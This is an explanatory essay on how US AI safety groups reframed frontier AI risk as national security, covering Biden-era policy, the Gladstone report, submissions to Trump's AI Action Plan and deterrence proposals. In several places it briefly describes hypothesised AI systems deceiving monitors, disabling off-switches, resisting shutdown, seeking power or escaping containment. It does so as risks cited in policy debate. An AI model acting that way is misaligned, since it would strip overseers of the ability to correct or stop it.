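# How US AI safety advocates recast frontier AI risk as a national security problem

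## AI safety advocacy in Washington before and after the 2024 election

AI safety advocates in the United States are researchers, think tanks and campaign groups that want the government to act against severe risks from advanced AI. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on the companies that build it. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly made a general safety argument, that a new technology might kill very many people, by accident or by design, and that its makers should have to show that it won't. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 made it much harder to win support for that argument. The new administration's stated aim was dominance in AI, and "safety" had come to sound like Biden-era regulation. Many advocates turned to a security framing, presenting AI risks as threats to the nation from adversaries, terrorists or uncontrolled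 systems rather than as matters of consumer protection, rights or general safety.

AI safety advocates' shift toward national security arguments was less sudden than it looks. They had used such arguments well before the 2024 election, and the Biden administration had written some of them into federal policy.

### Safety, security and four other terms

Safety means preventing harm whatever its cause, while security means protecting against a threat, usually from someone who intends harm. An engineer who looks for cracks in a wing works on safety, and a guard who screens passengers for weapons works on security. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) makes a similar aviation comparison. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published it in the week the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute kept its name until June 2025,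 when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute would now deal with harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech. The Center for AI Policy was more concerned that this left out accidents, such as a model malfunctioning while it helps to run a power grid, which could cause severe damage without a perpetrator.

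Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, as when a terrorist gets step-by-step help from a chatbot in growing a pathogen. Loss of control is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, for example because the system has disabled its own off-switch or deceives the staff who monitor it. Misuse is easy to describe as a security problem because there is an attacker. Loss of control is harder to describe that way because it starts as a design failure, which most people would call a safety problem. It becomes a security problem only for someone willing to treat the system itself as the adversary, and advocates have to argue for treating it that way.

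Race dynamics are the pressure on rival states or companies to cut precautions because each fears the other will get ahead. For example, a company might shorten its testing from two months to two weeks because a competitor is about to launch.

In international relations theory, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. For example, a government securitizes a health problem when it responds to an epidemic with soldiers and curfews and the public accepts those measures. Advocates can frame an issue as a security threat, but their audience may reject that framing, or accept it and draw a conclusion the advocates did not want. An official who comes to believe that AI could decide a war might want American companies to slow down and tighten security, or might want them to build faster than China.

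### What the advocates asked for

The best-known demand of 2023 came in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, urged AI developers to pause their biggest and most dangerous experiments for six months or longer. More than 30,000 people joined the call, according to the institute's *FLI Recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*. The institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* proposed more conventional measures for governments to take in the meantime: outside audits, limits on access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm.

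In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The statement did not propose a specific law. Dan Hendrycks, the group's director, used the nuclear comparison to argue for cooperation, saying that countries had worked together to make nuclear war less likely and would have to do the same for AI.

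The campaign group ControlAI went much further. In *Taking control*, written for the governments about to meet at the British AI Safety Summit, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. That was roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT. Only one multinational laboratory could exceed the cap, and it would be closed to outsiders, with security clearances and an isolated network. Companies working under the cap but above a lower threshold would have to provide positive evidence of safety before any dangerous experiment. Miotti wanted the laboratory to meet national-security standards, but the scheme was meant to end the AI race rather than win it.

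*Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap*, the Future of Life Institute's June 2024 programme for Congress, had chapters on security and one on deepfakes, but licensing was still its central proposal. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to prove them fit for release, and a central federal authority would oversee them. Above about 10²⁵ operations, a developer would be liable for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The programme also called for mandatory tests of whether AI systems could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and supported a bill to extend export controls (rules that forbid or license supplies to foreign countries) beyond chips to AI systems. But the institute warned that broad controls might be pushing China toward self-reliance, and suggested selling more chips to low-risk Chinese customers if the hardware could report its location.

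Of the advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation had the most conventional Washington style. Brad Carson, a former congressman and defense official, and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend launched it in March 2024 with a bipartisan pitch. Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024) described a plan to adapt rules that already worked in finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) listed three areas of work: current harms such as algorithmic bias, national security including export controls, and risks that had only begun to appear. The group has kept this wider agenda. When it opened an arm for state legislatures in September 2026, its brief covered both frontier risks and threats to workers and families, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*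 (2026).

### What the Biden administration built

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave these groups part of what they wanted, but it did not include a licence requirement. It set out eight principles for federal AI policy. The first was safety and security, and others covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. These others concern non-security harms, such as discrimination, job loss, privacy violations and injury to children, which officials do not usually treat as national security matters.

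The binding duties on frontier companies were much narrower than the principles, and they rested on security. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, to make companies report on what the order termed "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and the order gave three examples of how:

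- by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- by automating powerful cyberattacks
- by evading human control through deception or obfuscation

A federal definition of dangerous AI already included loss of control alongside weapons fifteen months before Trump took office. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times Miotti's proposed cap, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies above those thresholds had to report but did not have to stop or ask permission.

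Government testing was voluntary. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which Biden signed on 24 October, made it the main federal contact for AI developers. The institute was to test frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for "system autonomy", and "as appropriate" for risks to privacy and civil rights. FedScoop reported a 180-day deadline for preliminary tests of at least two models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give the institute access.

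None of this had a firm legal basis, so the institute's standing and the reporting duty depended on who was president. In July 2024, more than 45 organizations, companies and universities sent Congress a letter asking it to authorize the institute. Gastfriend (2024) announced the letter jointly with a technology trade association in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*. Congress did not authorize the institute before the election.

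### An early security case: the Gladstone report

The period's fullest national security argument for strict AI controls was a report published in March 2024. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees, wrote it for the State Department under a $250,000 contract. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who ran the company, had been briefing officials since 2021. In Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, they recalled that officials repeatedly agreed the risks were serious but said another office was responsible. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose staff deal with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, finally took an interest. Much of the appeal of a security framing was that the federal government already had a bureau for weapons proliferation but no office for extinction risk.

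After some 200 conversations with officials, company staff and outside experts, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, divided the danger into weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization, which is close to misuse, covers biological, chemical or cyber attacks that an AI system helps to design or carry out. Loss of control means that a system is so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain it. As VentureBeat summarized their reasoning, a very competent system with a badly chosen goal will look for effective ways to reach it, which for most goals include gaining power, resisting shutdown and misleading people, so the system needs no malice to be dangerous. This was a forecast about future systems, and Harris and colleagues conceded that the timing and degree of the risk were highly uncertain.

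Safety advocates blamed race dynamics for making both dangers worse. Each company expects the first to reach human-level AI to collect most of the profit, so each puts speed ahead of precaution. Advocates also argued that if the laboratories guard their models badly, a foreign power can steal one and use it against the United States. That argument could persuade people who were unmoved by warnings of extinction, because it gives someone who cares only about foreign rivals a reason to regulate American companies.

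Harris and colleagues proposed much the same remedies as the safety movement, and some of their proposals were harsher. They wanted interim safeguards and tighter chip controls within one to three years, then a new agency with power to license frontier models, then an international agency to verify compliance. Under their plan, Congress would outlaw training models above a computing threshold, which the new agency might set just above the level used for GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They also wanted officials to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, with jail among the possible penalties.

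Security language did not make this package easier to pass. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training ban without an outside shock. The State Department did not respond to the magazine's questions, and the report carried a disclaimer on its first page that its views were not the government's. Mark Beall, the third author and a former Defense Department official, had by then left to start a political action committee. Its goal was to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, but Congress passed none.

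Gladstone's idea of security differed from what came later. It wanted to keep chips and models away from foreign rivals, but it also feared an arms race in human-level AI, and its plan ended in international law. None of the plan's five lines of effort covered discrimination, privacy or jobs. Other writers focused the security case on rivalry with China, most visibly Leopold Aschenbrenner in the June 2024 essays "Situational Awareness".

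Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost any policymaker would take the risks seriously after a clear explanation. Afterwards, large companies spent heavily to lobby for light regulation, others demanded a complete halt, and it became hard to maintain a position in between. The 2024 election deepened this division.

### January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, through Executive Order 14148 (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, notes). Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving this, which became the AI Action Plan. It also required them to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with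 the new policy.

The order names national security as one of the purposes of AI dominance and puts the president's national security adviser among the three officials in charge of the plan. Though the order does not contain the word "safety", an advocate looking for an opening could easily have found one in these references to national security.

Biden had also wanted the United States to lead in AI, and his October 2024 memorandum warned about losing ground to strategic competitors. But he tied leadership to safeguards, while Trump told officials to search the existing safeguards for obstacles. This led to what one can call dominance politics, an approach that judges AI policy mainly by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China.

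The advocates' problem was partly one of reputation. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, a post from early 2025, the policy analyst Anton Leicht recalled that framing had been easy two years earlier, when advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies. By the time he wrote, politicians associated "AI safety" with Biden-era regulation. Vice President JD Vance had disavowed the term at the Paris AI summit, and Democrats were doing little to defend it.

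Leicht doubted that renaming AI safety "AI security" would help. Anyone who argued for limits on open models under the new name would soon look like the same person who had argued for them under the old one, and would need a better reason for the change than its appeal to Republicans. Adding secure data centers and tough export controls to the old programme had not removed its negative associations. Many advocates would also be inconsistent, because they had long worried about securitization and race dynamics and would now be inviting both. This is one sympathetic critic's judgment, though Gladstone's experience fits it. Gladstone had won State Department backing with a security argument, but its demands remained as politically difficult as before.

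Advocates adopted the security framing anyway, in many versions, and three questions help in judging each one. Did it lead to a law, an office, a budget or a government action, or only to a change in vocabulary? Did it intensify the AI race by giving officials another reason to outbuild China or loosen precautions at home? And did it leave out non-security harms or accidents that involve no adversary?

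## How advocates wrote to the Trump administration about its AI Action Plan

In the weeks after the November 2024 election, safety advocates circulated advice on how to work with the incoming Republicans. They predicted that national security, followed closely by economic interests, would dominate any American regulation of AI for the next four years, so they recommended starting with goals they already shared with Republicans. Closer tracking of the chip supply chain, for example, would make smuggling to China harder and give officials practice in overseeing AI. Both camps could also support limits on AI systems that help people build biological or nuclear weapons, and better security at AI companies, since a thief who copies a model takes American intellectual property as well as a dangerous tool.

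The advice gave only "moderate" weight to whether a project fit American interests, but it ruled out proposals that openly went against them. It recommended that advocates talk about specific security dangers rather than extinction, and about benefits to American consumers rather than limits on companies. Treaties devoted to AI safety seemed unpromising because they would mostly restrict American companies and bring the United States no quick benefit. The Defense Department might become an ally, as Republicans were less likely to cut its budget than a civilian agency's. Elon Musk, who had long worried about AI and now had influence with Trump, might also make the administration more receptive.

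As a guide to what might pass, this was reasonable. It had little to say about what advocates might lose by following it.

### The consultation

Advocates soon had a chance to try the approach when, on 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to put in the AI Action Plan. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) set a deadline of 15 March. NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page kept by the federal office that ran the consultation, lists 10,068 responses.

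Officials wanted ideas for sustaining American dominance and for keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back. That was awkward for safety advocates, who had spent two years asking for requirements. Most groups argued, at least in their opening paragraphs, that the United States would not stay ahead without some rules, rather than disputing the aim. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2025), wrote of making AI a source of national strength rather than vulnerability. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) was about building trust in American AI and denying advantages to adversaries. In its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), the Center for AI Policy agreed that the United States could "solidify its position as the leader in AI", then warned that today's systems were "fundamentally insecure and unreliable".

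The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organization of the Center for AI Safety, went furthest in adopting the language of competition. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* described a narrow window for the United States to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". Two years earlier, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had argued for cooperation between countries.

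### The Future of Life Institute's requests

On 14 March, the Future of Life Institute submitted six groups of requests, written by Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) mentions his 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader. It also mentions that Musk had funded the institute's first research grants and was still one of its advisers.

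The opening request was to "protect the presidency" from losing power to an out-of-control AI or a rival authority. Van Beek reasoned that a system able to improve or copy itself could develop beyond its original programming until nobody could control it. Such a system, or a rival using one, could then undermine the president's authority. This is the familiar loss-of-control argument, presented as a threat to the presidency rather than to humanity.

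Van Beek made three main demands. The government should impose a moratorium on developing AI systems that could escape human control. It should gain a clear view of AI companies' work on superintelligence, perhaps through a new office in the National Security Council. And it should require every advanced AI system to have an off-switch that automatically halts the system when it behaves dangerously and that only a person can reset. The most capable systems would need a dead-man's switch, which stops a system unless someone keeps telling it to continue.

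These demands had technical gaps. Van Beek did not propose a test for whether a system has the potential to escape control, though the scope of the moratorium would depend on one. He also wanted the off-switches tested regularly, but did not explain how a switch would work against a system clever enough to disable it.

Van Beek put antitrust under the same heading. He cited a January 2025 report by Federal Trade Commission staff on the multibillion-dollar partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. He also cited an earlier commission study, which found that five large technology companies had not reported 94 deals above the size at which companies must normally notify the government. He wanted advance notice of AI mergers and investments, and closer scrutiny of agreements between AI developers and large technology companies.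 There are ordinary competition arguments for these measures. Van Beek also claimed that consolidation makes people more likely to lose power to an out-of-control AI, but he didn't explain how, and officials might find a few large companies easier to supervise than many small ones.

In the export proposal, Van Beek coined the name "RESTRICT" for a small class of frontier models that could help an adversary, for example by enabling terrorists to build a biological weapon. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would decide which models belonged in this class. Its experts would consider whether a model could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists make weapons, and how the intelligence agencies assessed the threat. Export controls would apply to these models even if a company published them for anyone to download. Clusters of chips running them would need a licence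 renewed by regular signals from authorized servers. A chip would switch itself off if the signals stopped or if it detected that it was outside an approved area.

Van Beek also wanted AI companies to earn privileged access to the power grid by showing they could prevent foreign theft of their models. His reasons were muddled, since he wrote mostly about attackers who might tamper with AI systems inside the grid, which is a different problem. But the bargain was clever, because the companies badly needed electricity and the government could help them get it.

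Van Beek aimed other requests at particular parts of Trump's coalition. For religious conservatives, he proposed that the White House Faith Office help lead a council of religious representatives to advise on AI, and he asked officials to guard against anti-religious bias in AI systems. For populists, he asked the labor secretary to track AI's effect on jobs in each state. He wanted a ban on AI systems with superhuman powers of persuasion, and he justified it partly by citing Trump's order, which had called for AI free from "engineered social agendas". He used the same phrase when arguing for a whistleblower programme, alongside "dangerous signs of AI control loss". He also proposed that companies be required to report critical security incidents within 72 hours.

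### Old demands and new reasons

Most of the programme predated Trump's return. The moratorium grew out of the institute's 2023 call for a pause, which covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. *Turning Vision into Action*, the institute's June 2024 programme for Congress, already included the whistleblower protections, the controls on openly published models, and the chips that report their location and can be switched off. Van Beek added the references to the presidency and the Faith Office, and the complaint about ideological agendas.

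Shortly before the plan came out, Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, gave AI researchers a talk titled *The White House AI Action Plan*. He listed what a serious plan would contain, including mandatory tests for weapons risks, monitoring of the labor market, a halt to work on systems that copy or improve themselves, and a way to shut down any model. The list did not mention the presidency or the Faith Office. Brakel had only a few minutes, so the omission is only weak evidence that the institute chose those justifications to suit the administration.

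The submission reworded some old demands and left out others. Van Beek did not ask for the developer licences or liability rules that the Future of Life Institute had wanted in 2024. The only licence in his submission was for chips. He also dropped the chapters on deepfakes and autonomous weapons. The 2024 programme had warned of discrimination against disadvantaged communities, but the only groups he named as possible victims of bias were religious ones.

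Van Beek also changed the institute's treatment of China. He kept its preference for targeted export controls but put it under the heading "End the free giveaway of US frontier AI technology to adversaries", and he dropped the idea of easing trade with low-risk Chinese customers. Overall, the institute kept its most radical demand, the moratorium, and gave up several of the more ordinary regulatory ones, which is strange for a submission meant to be politically realistic. One possible explanation is that a ban on "uncontrollable" AI is easier to describe as a security measure than a new federal regulator is.

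### ControlAI and the security think tanks

ControlAI also appealed to Trump, but it conceded less. In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), the group accepted the goal of dominance for "tool" or "narrow" AI, systems built for limited purposes such as cancer research. But it argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, was perhaps two to four years away and would endanger the country that built it. AI companies planned to hand AI research over to such systems. Once they did, ControlAI argued, no company or country would control what happened next, and winning the race would be worthless. The submission compared AGI to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

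This national security argument gives officials no reason to race, but it depends on the premise that nobody can control superintelligence. An official who thinks American companies might control it, or who fears that China will try to build it anyway, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

ControlAI asked Congress to turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator called the US AI Security Institute. It would be modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission, with commissioners from both parties, and funded by fees from AI companies. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Separate licences would apply to data centers above a certain speed and to anyone building an application on a licensed model. The regulator would ban superintelligence, as well as AI systems that improve other AI systems or break out of their designated environments,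 and it could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

ControlAI's training threshold was ten times the cap that its own Andrea Miotti had proposed in 2023, and developers could now exceed it with a licence. The plan no longer included a multinational laboratory, but ControlAI still wanted an international agreement that would include China, the kind of proposal that the post-election advice had dismissed. The group told the administration that the agreement could be "the biggest deal in human history", in which other countries would accept American standards and "pay their fair share". It added that the deal would matter more than any arms-control effort that had won a Nobel Peace Prize.

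The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank that advises national security officials, had less need to change its tone because it had worked on AI and the battlefield since 2017. Its *Comments in response to the OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) called AI the country's top national security priority and asked for a new strategy built around that claim. The institute's main practical concern was that foreign governments would steal or sabotage frontier models. It expected such attacks to become more tempting once AI systems could automate AI research, because even small acts of sabotage could then add up to a large setback. It thought this automation might arrive within the following year or so.

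The think tank proposed preparing laboratories for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale for protecting AI models against attacks by nation-states. Companies would do the engineering work in advance, with government support, so that any company that chose to adopt the protections could have them in place within one to three months. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that some of the same protections would help against malicious insiders and against AI agents acting on their own. This may be the best example of the shared ground that the post-election advice had recommended, because people could support the measure whether they worried more about spies or about loss of control.

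The think tank and the Future of Life Institute disagreed about antitrust. Van Beek wanted officials to guard against collusion among AI companies, while the think tank wanted limited exemptions from antitrust law so companies could work together on security. A carefully written rule could do both, but people worried about concentrated corporate power will want different limits on the exemption than people worried about Chinese spies.

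A security background did not always lead to a harder line on China, either. Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, organized their advice in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* around promoting and protecting American dominance. They wanted tighter chip controls and safer laboratories, but also regular talks with China about AI security, which Van Beek did not ask for.

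### What the administration took up

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. It included more than 90 federal actions, Will Steakin of ABC News reported in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compared the contest over AI to the space race. The three officials who signed the introduction promised near its end to keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

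The actions fell under three headings, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, has the text of all three:

- **Innovation:** Officials would look for federal rules to repeal and consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds. They would encourage open models and buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". NIST would remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.
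- **Infrastructure:** Data centers, chip factories and power plants would get faster permits, and the government would offer federal land for data centers.
- **Diplomacy and security:** The government would promote American AI exports to allies and tighten chip controls. It would also test frontier models for security risks, a job for CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, and require stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

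One item in the plan's innovation section could have come from a safety organization. The White House acknowledged that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It told the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to start a programme on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), control (ways to keep a model in check even if it misbehaves) and robustness. Safety researchers had worked on interpretability and control for years, and the government now had a military reason to fund that work.

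The table compares the main requests with the plan.

| Request | Result | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI reliability and robustness | Adopted | A Pentagon-led research programme |
| Better enforcement of chip export controls | Adopted | Joint work by the Commerce Department and intelligence officials |
| Tracking AI's effect on jobs | Adopted | A research hub at the Labor Department, with no state-by-state count |
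| Chips that report their location | In part | An instruction to explore the idea, with no automatic shutdown |
| Protecting AI companies from spies | In part | Cooperation with companies, and new standards only for military and intelligence data centers |
| Reporting of AI incidents | In part | Response planning and encouragement to share information, with no duty to report |
| Moratorium or ban on uncontrollable AI | Ignored | Nothing |
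| Mandatory off-switches | Ignored | Nothing beyond the research programme |
| Licences and an independent regulator | Ignored | Testing in partnership with developers |
| Export controls on dangerous open models | Ignored | Support for open models |
| Tougher antitrust enforcement | Ignored | A review of past Federal Trade Commission cases for burdens on AI |
| A role for the Faith Office | Ignored | Nothing |

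The matches at the top of the table do not prove that safety advocates influenced the plan. There were some 10,000 responses, so nearly any action in the plan would have matched somebody's request. Groups with quite different aims also asked for the same things. IFP, a think tank that favors faster innovation, asked for large research projects on AI reliability and security, more government capacity to evaluate models, and better export controls. Trump's January order had already called for AI free of ideological bias, so Van Beek was asking for something the administration had decided to do.

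Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a White House adviser, as the plan's main staff drafter. Ball's earlier *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* described how a Trump administration could research, evaluate and, if necessary, reduce major AI risks. The plan's testing and research sections may owe more to his existing views than to any submission.

The requests that the administration ignored are more informative. All of them except the Faith Office council would have put new burdens on American AI companies. Van Beek had justified the moratorium by appealing to the president's own power, and ControlAI had justified its ban by appealing to the survival of the United States, but the plan doesn't mention a ban. Officials accepted security arguments for research, testing and restrictions on foreigners, but rejected them for domestic restrictions.

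The Institute for Security and Technology, which has a long record in national security, responded two days after the plan came out. Its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) welcomed the plan for reflecting many of the institute's concerns but called the failure to address AGI a "missed opportunity". The institute also saw a tension between guarding American AI and promoting open models, since Chinese laboratories and military bodies could use any models that American companies released openly.

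The moratorium proposal has done no better since. At a public event in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An argument about the presidency does not address that objection, and ControlAI's argument addresses it only for people who already believe that the winner of the race would lose control too.

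### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht had doubted that renaming AI safety would help. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht argued more broadly against political opportunism by AI policy groups of all kinds, including developers, and pointed readers to the responses to the Action Plan consultation for clumsy examples.

The first objection concerns credibility. Everybody wants an administration's favor once it is in power, so a group that changes its language at that point has an obvious motive. Republican officials notice when an organization with a long record of left-leaning regulatory proposals starts talking about American supremacy. Bad imitations of their language can also seem contemptuous, as if Republicans would support anything with the right slogan. According to Leicht, AI policy groups are especially likely to get this wrong, because the field is young and few people in it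 have experience of party politics. A group that fails loses its standing as a fairly neutral expert.

ControlAI's appeal for the biggest deal in history closely fits Leicht's example of groups that recommend a bargain because "Trump is a dealmaker". The Future of Life Institute fits his criticism less well. Leicht complained partly that these groups had no credible people to speak for them, but Van Beek had spent two decades working for a leading Republican. He still persuaded the administration to do almost nothing that it was not already inclined to do. That suggests that the content of the demands was a bigger obstacle than who presented them, although Leicht would probably reply that the presidency argument was a stretch whoever made it.

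Leicht's next objection was that courting Republicans loses support among Democrats. An alliance with one party is believable only if it involves commitments that the other party dislikes. Democrats were also looking for a technology policy of their own in 2025, and groups busy with the White House would miss the chance to shape it. If Democrats came to associate sensible AI policy with Trump, they might oppose it by reflex and repeal it later, as Trump had done with Biden's order. Leicht thought the most likely outcome was even worse, because the groups would fail to persuade Republicans and would sound so right-wing in the attempt that Democrats rejected them too.

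Some advocates might answer that only the current administration matters if AI systems become transformative before 2029. Leicht replied that even then, policymakers would face years of decisions about jobs, the spread of the technology and the balance of power between countries. The exception would be a runaway in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that policymakers have nothing left to decide. Leicht thought this too unlikely to plan around, but conceded that people who expect it could reasonably dismiss most of the argument. Many safety advocates take that possibility seriously, so it is probably the main source of disagreement between Leicht and the groups Leicht criticized. Leicht also warned that Republicans could lose the midterms and the next presidential election, so a close alliance with them might soon be of little use.

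Policy groups should drop proposals that no Congress would ever pass. A third drawback of thinking too much about current politics is that they will also drop proposals that might pass in a later Congress, and nobody will have developed them when conditions change. The Future of Life Institute's submission partly supports this objection, because it left out liability and developer licensing, which the institute had proposed within the previous nine months. But Van Beek kept the moratorium even though it had no chance either, which shows the objection's limits.

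Finally, Leicht worried that advocates were helping officials justify bad policy. In 2025 the administration scrapped a Biden-era framework that controlled the global spread of advanced AI chips, which allowed large sales to the Middle East. Most specialists in frontier AI policy opposed this, but officials said that the United States had to "win the AI race." Leicht argued that the phrase was common partly because AI policy groups had been quick to repeat it.

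Leicht rightly warned against overstating the point. The administration had made dominance its goal in January 2025, before the consultation opened, and companies had their own reasons to talk about China. According to Brakel, their lobbyists presented almost any government action as a surrender to China and pressed for federal law to override the states. A few submissions from safety groups probably made little difference to how often people in Washington talked about a race. But they made it harder for those groups to object when others used the argument against them.

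Leicht thought appeals to Republicans could be reasonable. Some groups had long cared about competition with China or the dangers of overregulation, and could say so sincerely. Leicht also saw promise in trusted manufacturing and, given the Trump movement's commitment to American workers, in work on AI and jobs. But to build support on those two issues, groups would have to change their policies as well as how they described them.

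Leicht saw no natural fit for less adversarial treaties with China, close oversight of AI companies, liability, or most of what people used to call AI ethics. He thought groups working on these would do better to remain independent experts or help Democrats write their platform.

This division matches the table fairly well. The plan included export enforcement and job tracking, but not licences, antitrust or the deal with China. The request for job tracking is perhaps the most instructive, because Van Beek made it without mentioning an adversary, arguing only that American workers might lose their jobs.

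## Superintelligence Strategy: a safety group proposes deterrence

Most of the groups that wrote to the White House in March 2025 added security reasons to demands they already had. That month, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published a broader plan with two well-connected technology executives, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advised governments on how to handle superintelligence, or AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposed that the United States and China each keep the ability to wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects, so that neither would dare to start one.

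### Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a very different plan in June 2024, in the essays "Situational Awareness". He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve so fast that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. He argued that companies could not protect the technology from foreign spies, so the government would have to take charge. Aschenbrenner also worried about safety, but thought the way to achieve it was for an alliance of democracies to build a "healthy lead". That lead would let the alliance slow down at dangerous moments and enforce safety norms on everyone else. His precedent was nuclear policy, in which the United States had offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb, and had backed the offer with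 military power.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that Americans had come to believe a race was underway.

Some safety advocates with a background in international relations objected to this approach in early 2025. They pointed out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Afghanistan and still left in 2021, because countries rarely commit everything they have to a war. They also argued that a country that seeks permanent dominance gives its rivals a reason to unite against it, and that American officials might bring about the arms race they feared if they treated every advance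 in AI as a military matter.

### What the new strategy kept and rejected

Hendrycks and his co-authors kept most of Aschenbrenner's premises. They too expected what they called an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. If only one country had the resulting AI, it might invent weapons that neutralize its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Its advantage, they wrote, "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

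*Superintelligence Strategy* rejected Aschenbrenner's call for a crash national project. Such a project makes sense only if China's leaders would let the United States build a machine for dominating them. The decisive advantage that advocates of racing expect from superintelligence would give those leaders a strong reason to sabotage the project, and an enormous computing complex would be hard to hide and easy to attack.

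The risk of losing control of an AI gives a rival another reason to attack. An American superintelligence would threaten China whether it obeyed its makers or escaped them, so Hendrycks and colleagues think a foreign government might attack even a project whose builders had no hostile intentions, because it feared an accident. This turns an old safety concern into an ordinary problem of national defense without treating the AI system itself as an enemy.

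The Future of Life Institute was asking for a moratorium that same month, but Hendrycks and colleagues thought a voluntary one would fail and that a halt would need force behind it. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as advanced hacking. Without a way to verify compliance, each government would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center, as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Yudkowsky wanted countries to agree first and use force to uphold the agreement, while Hendrycks and colleagues started with force and hoped that agreements would follow.

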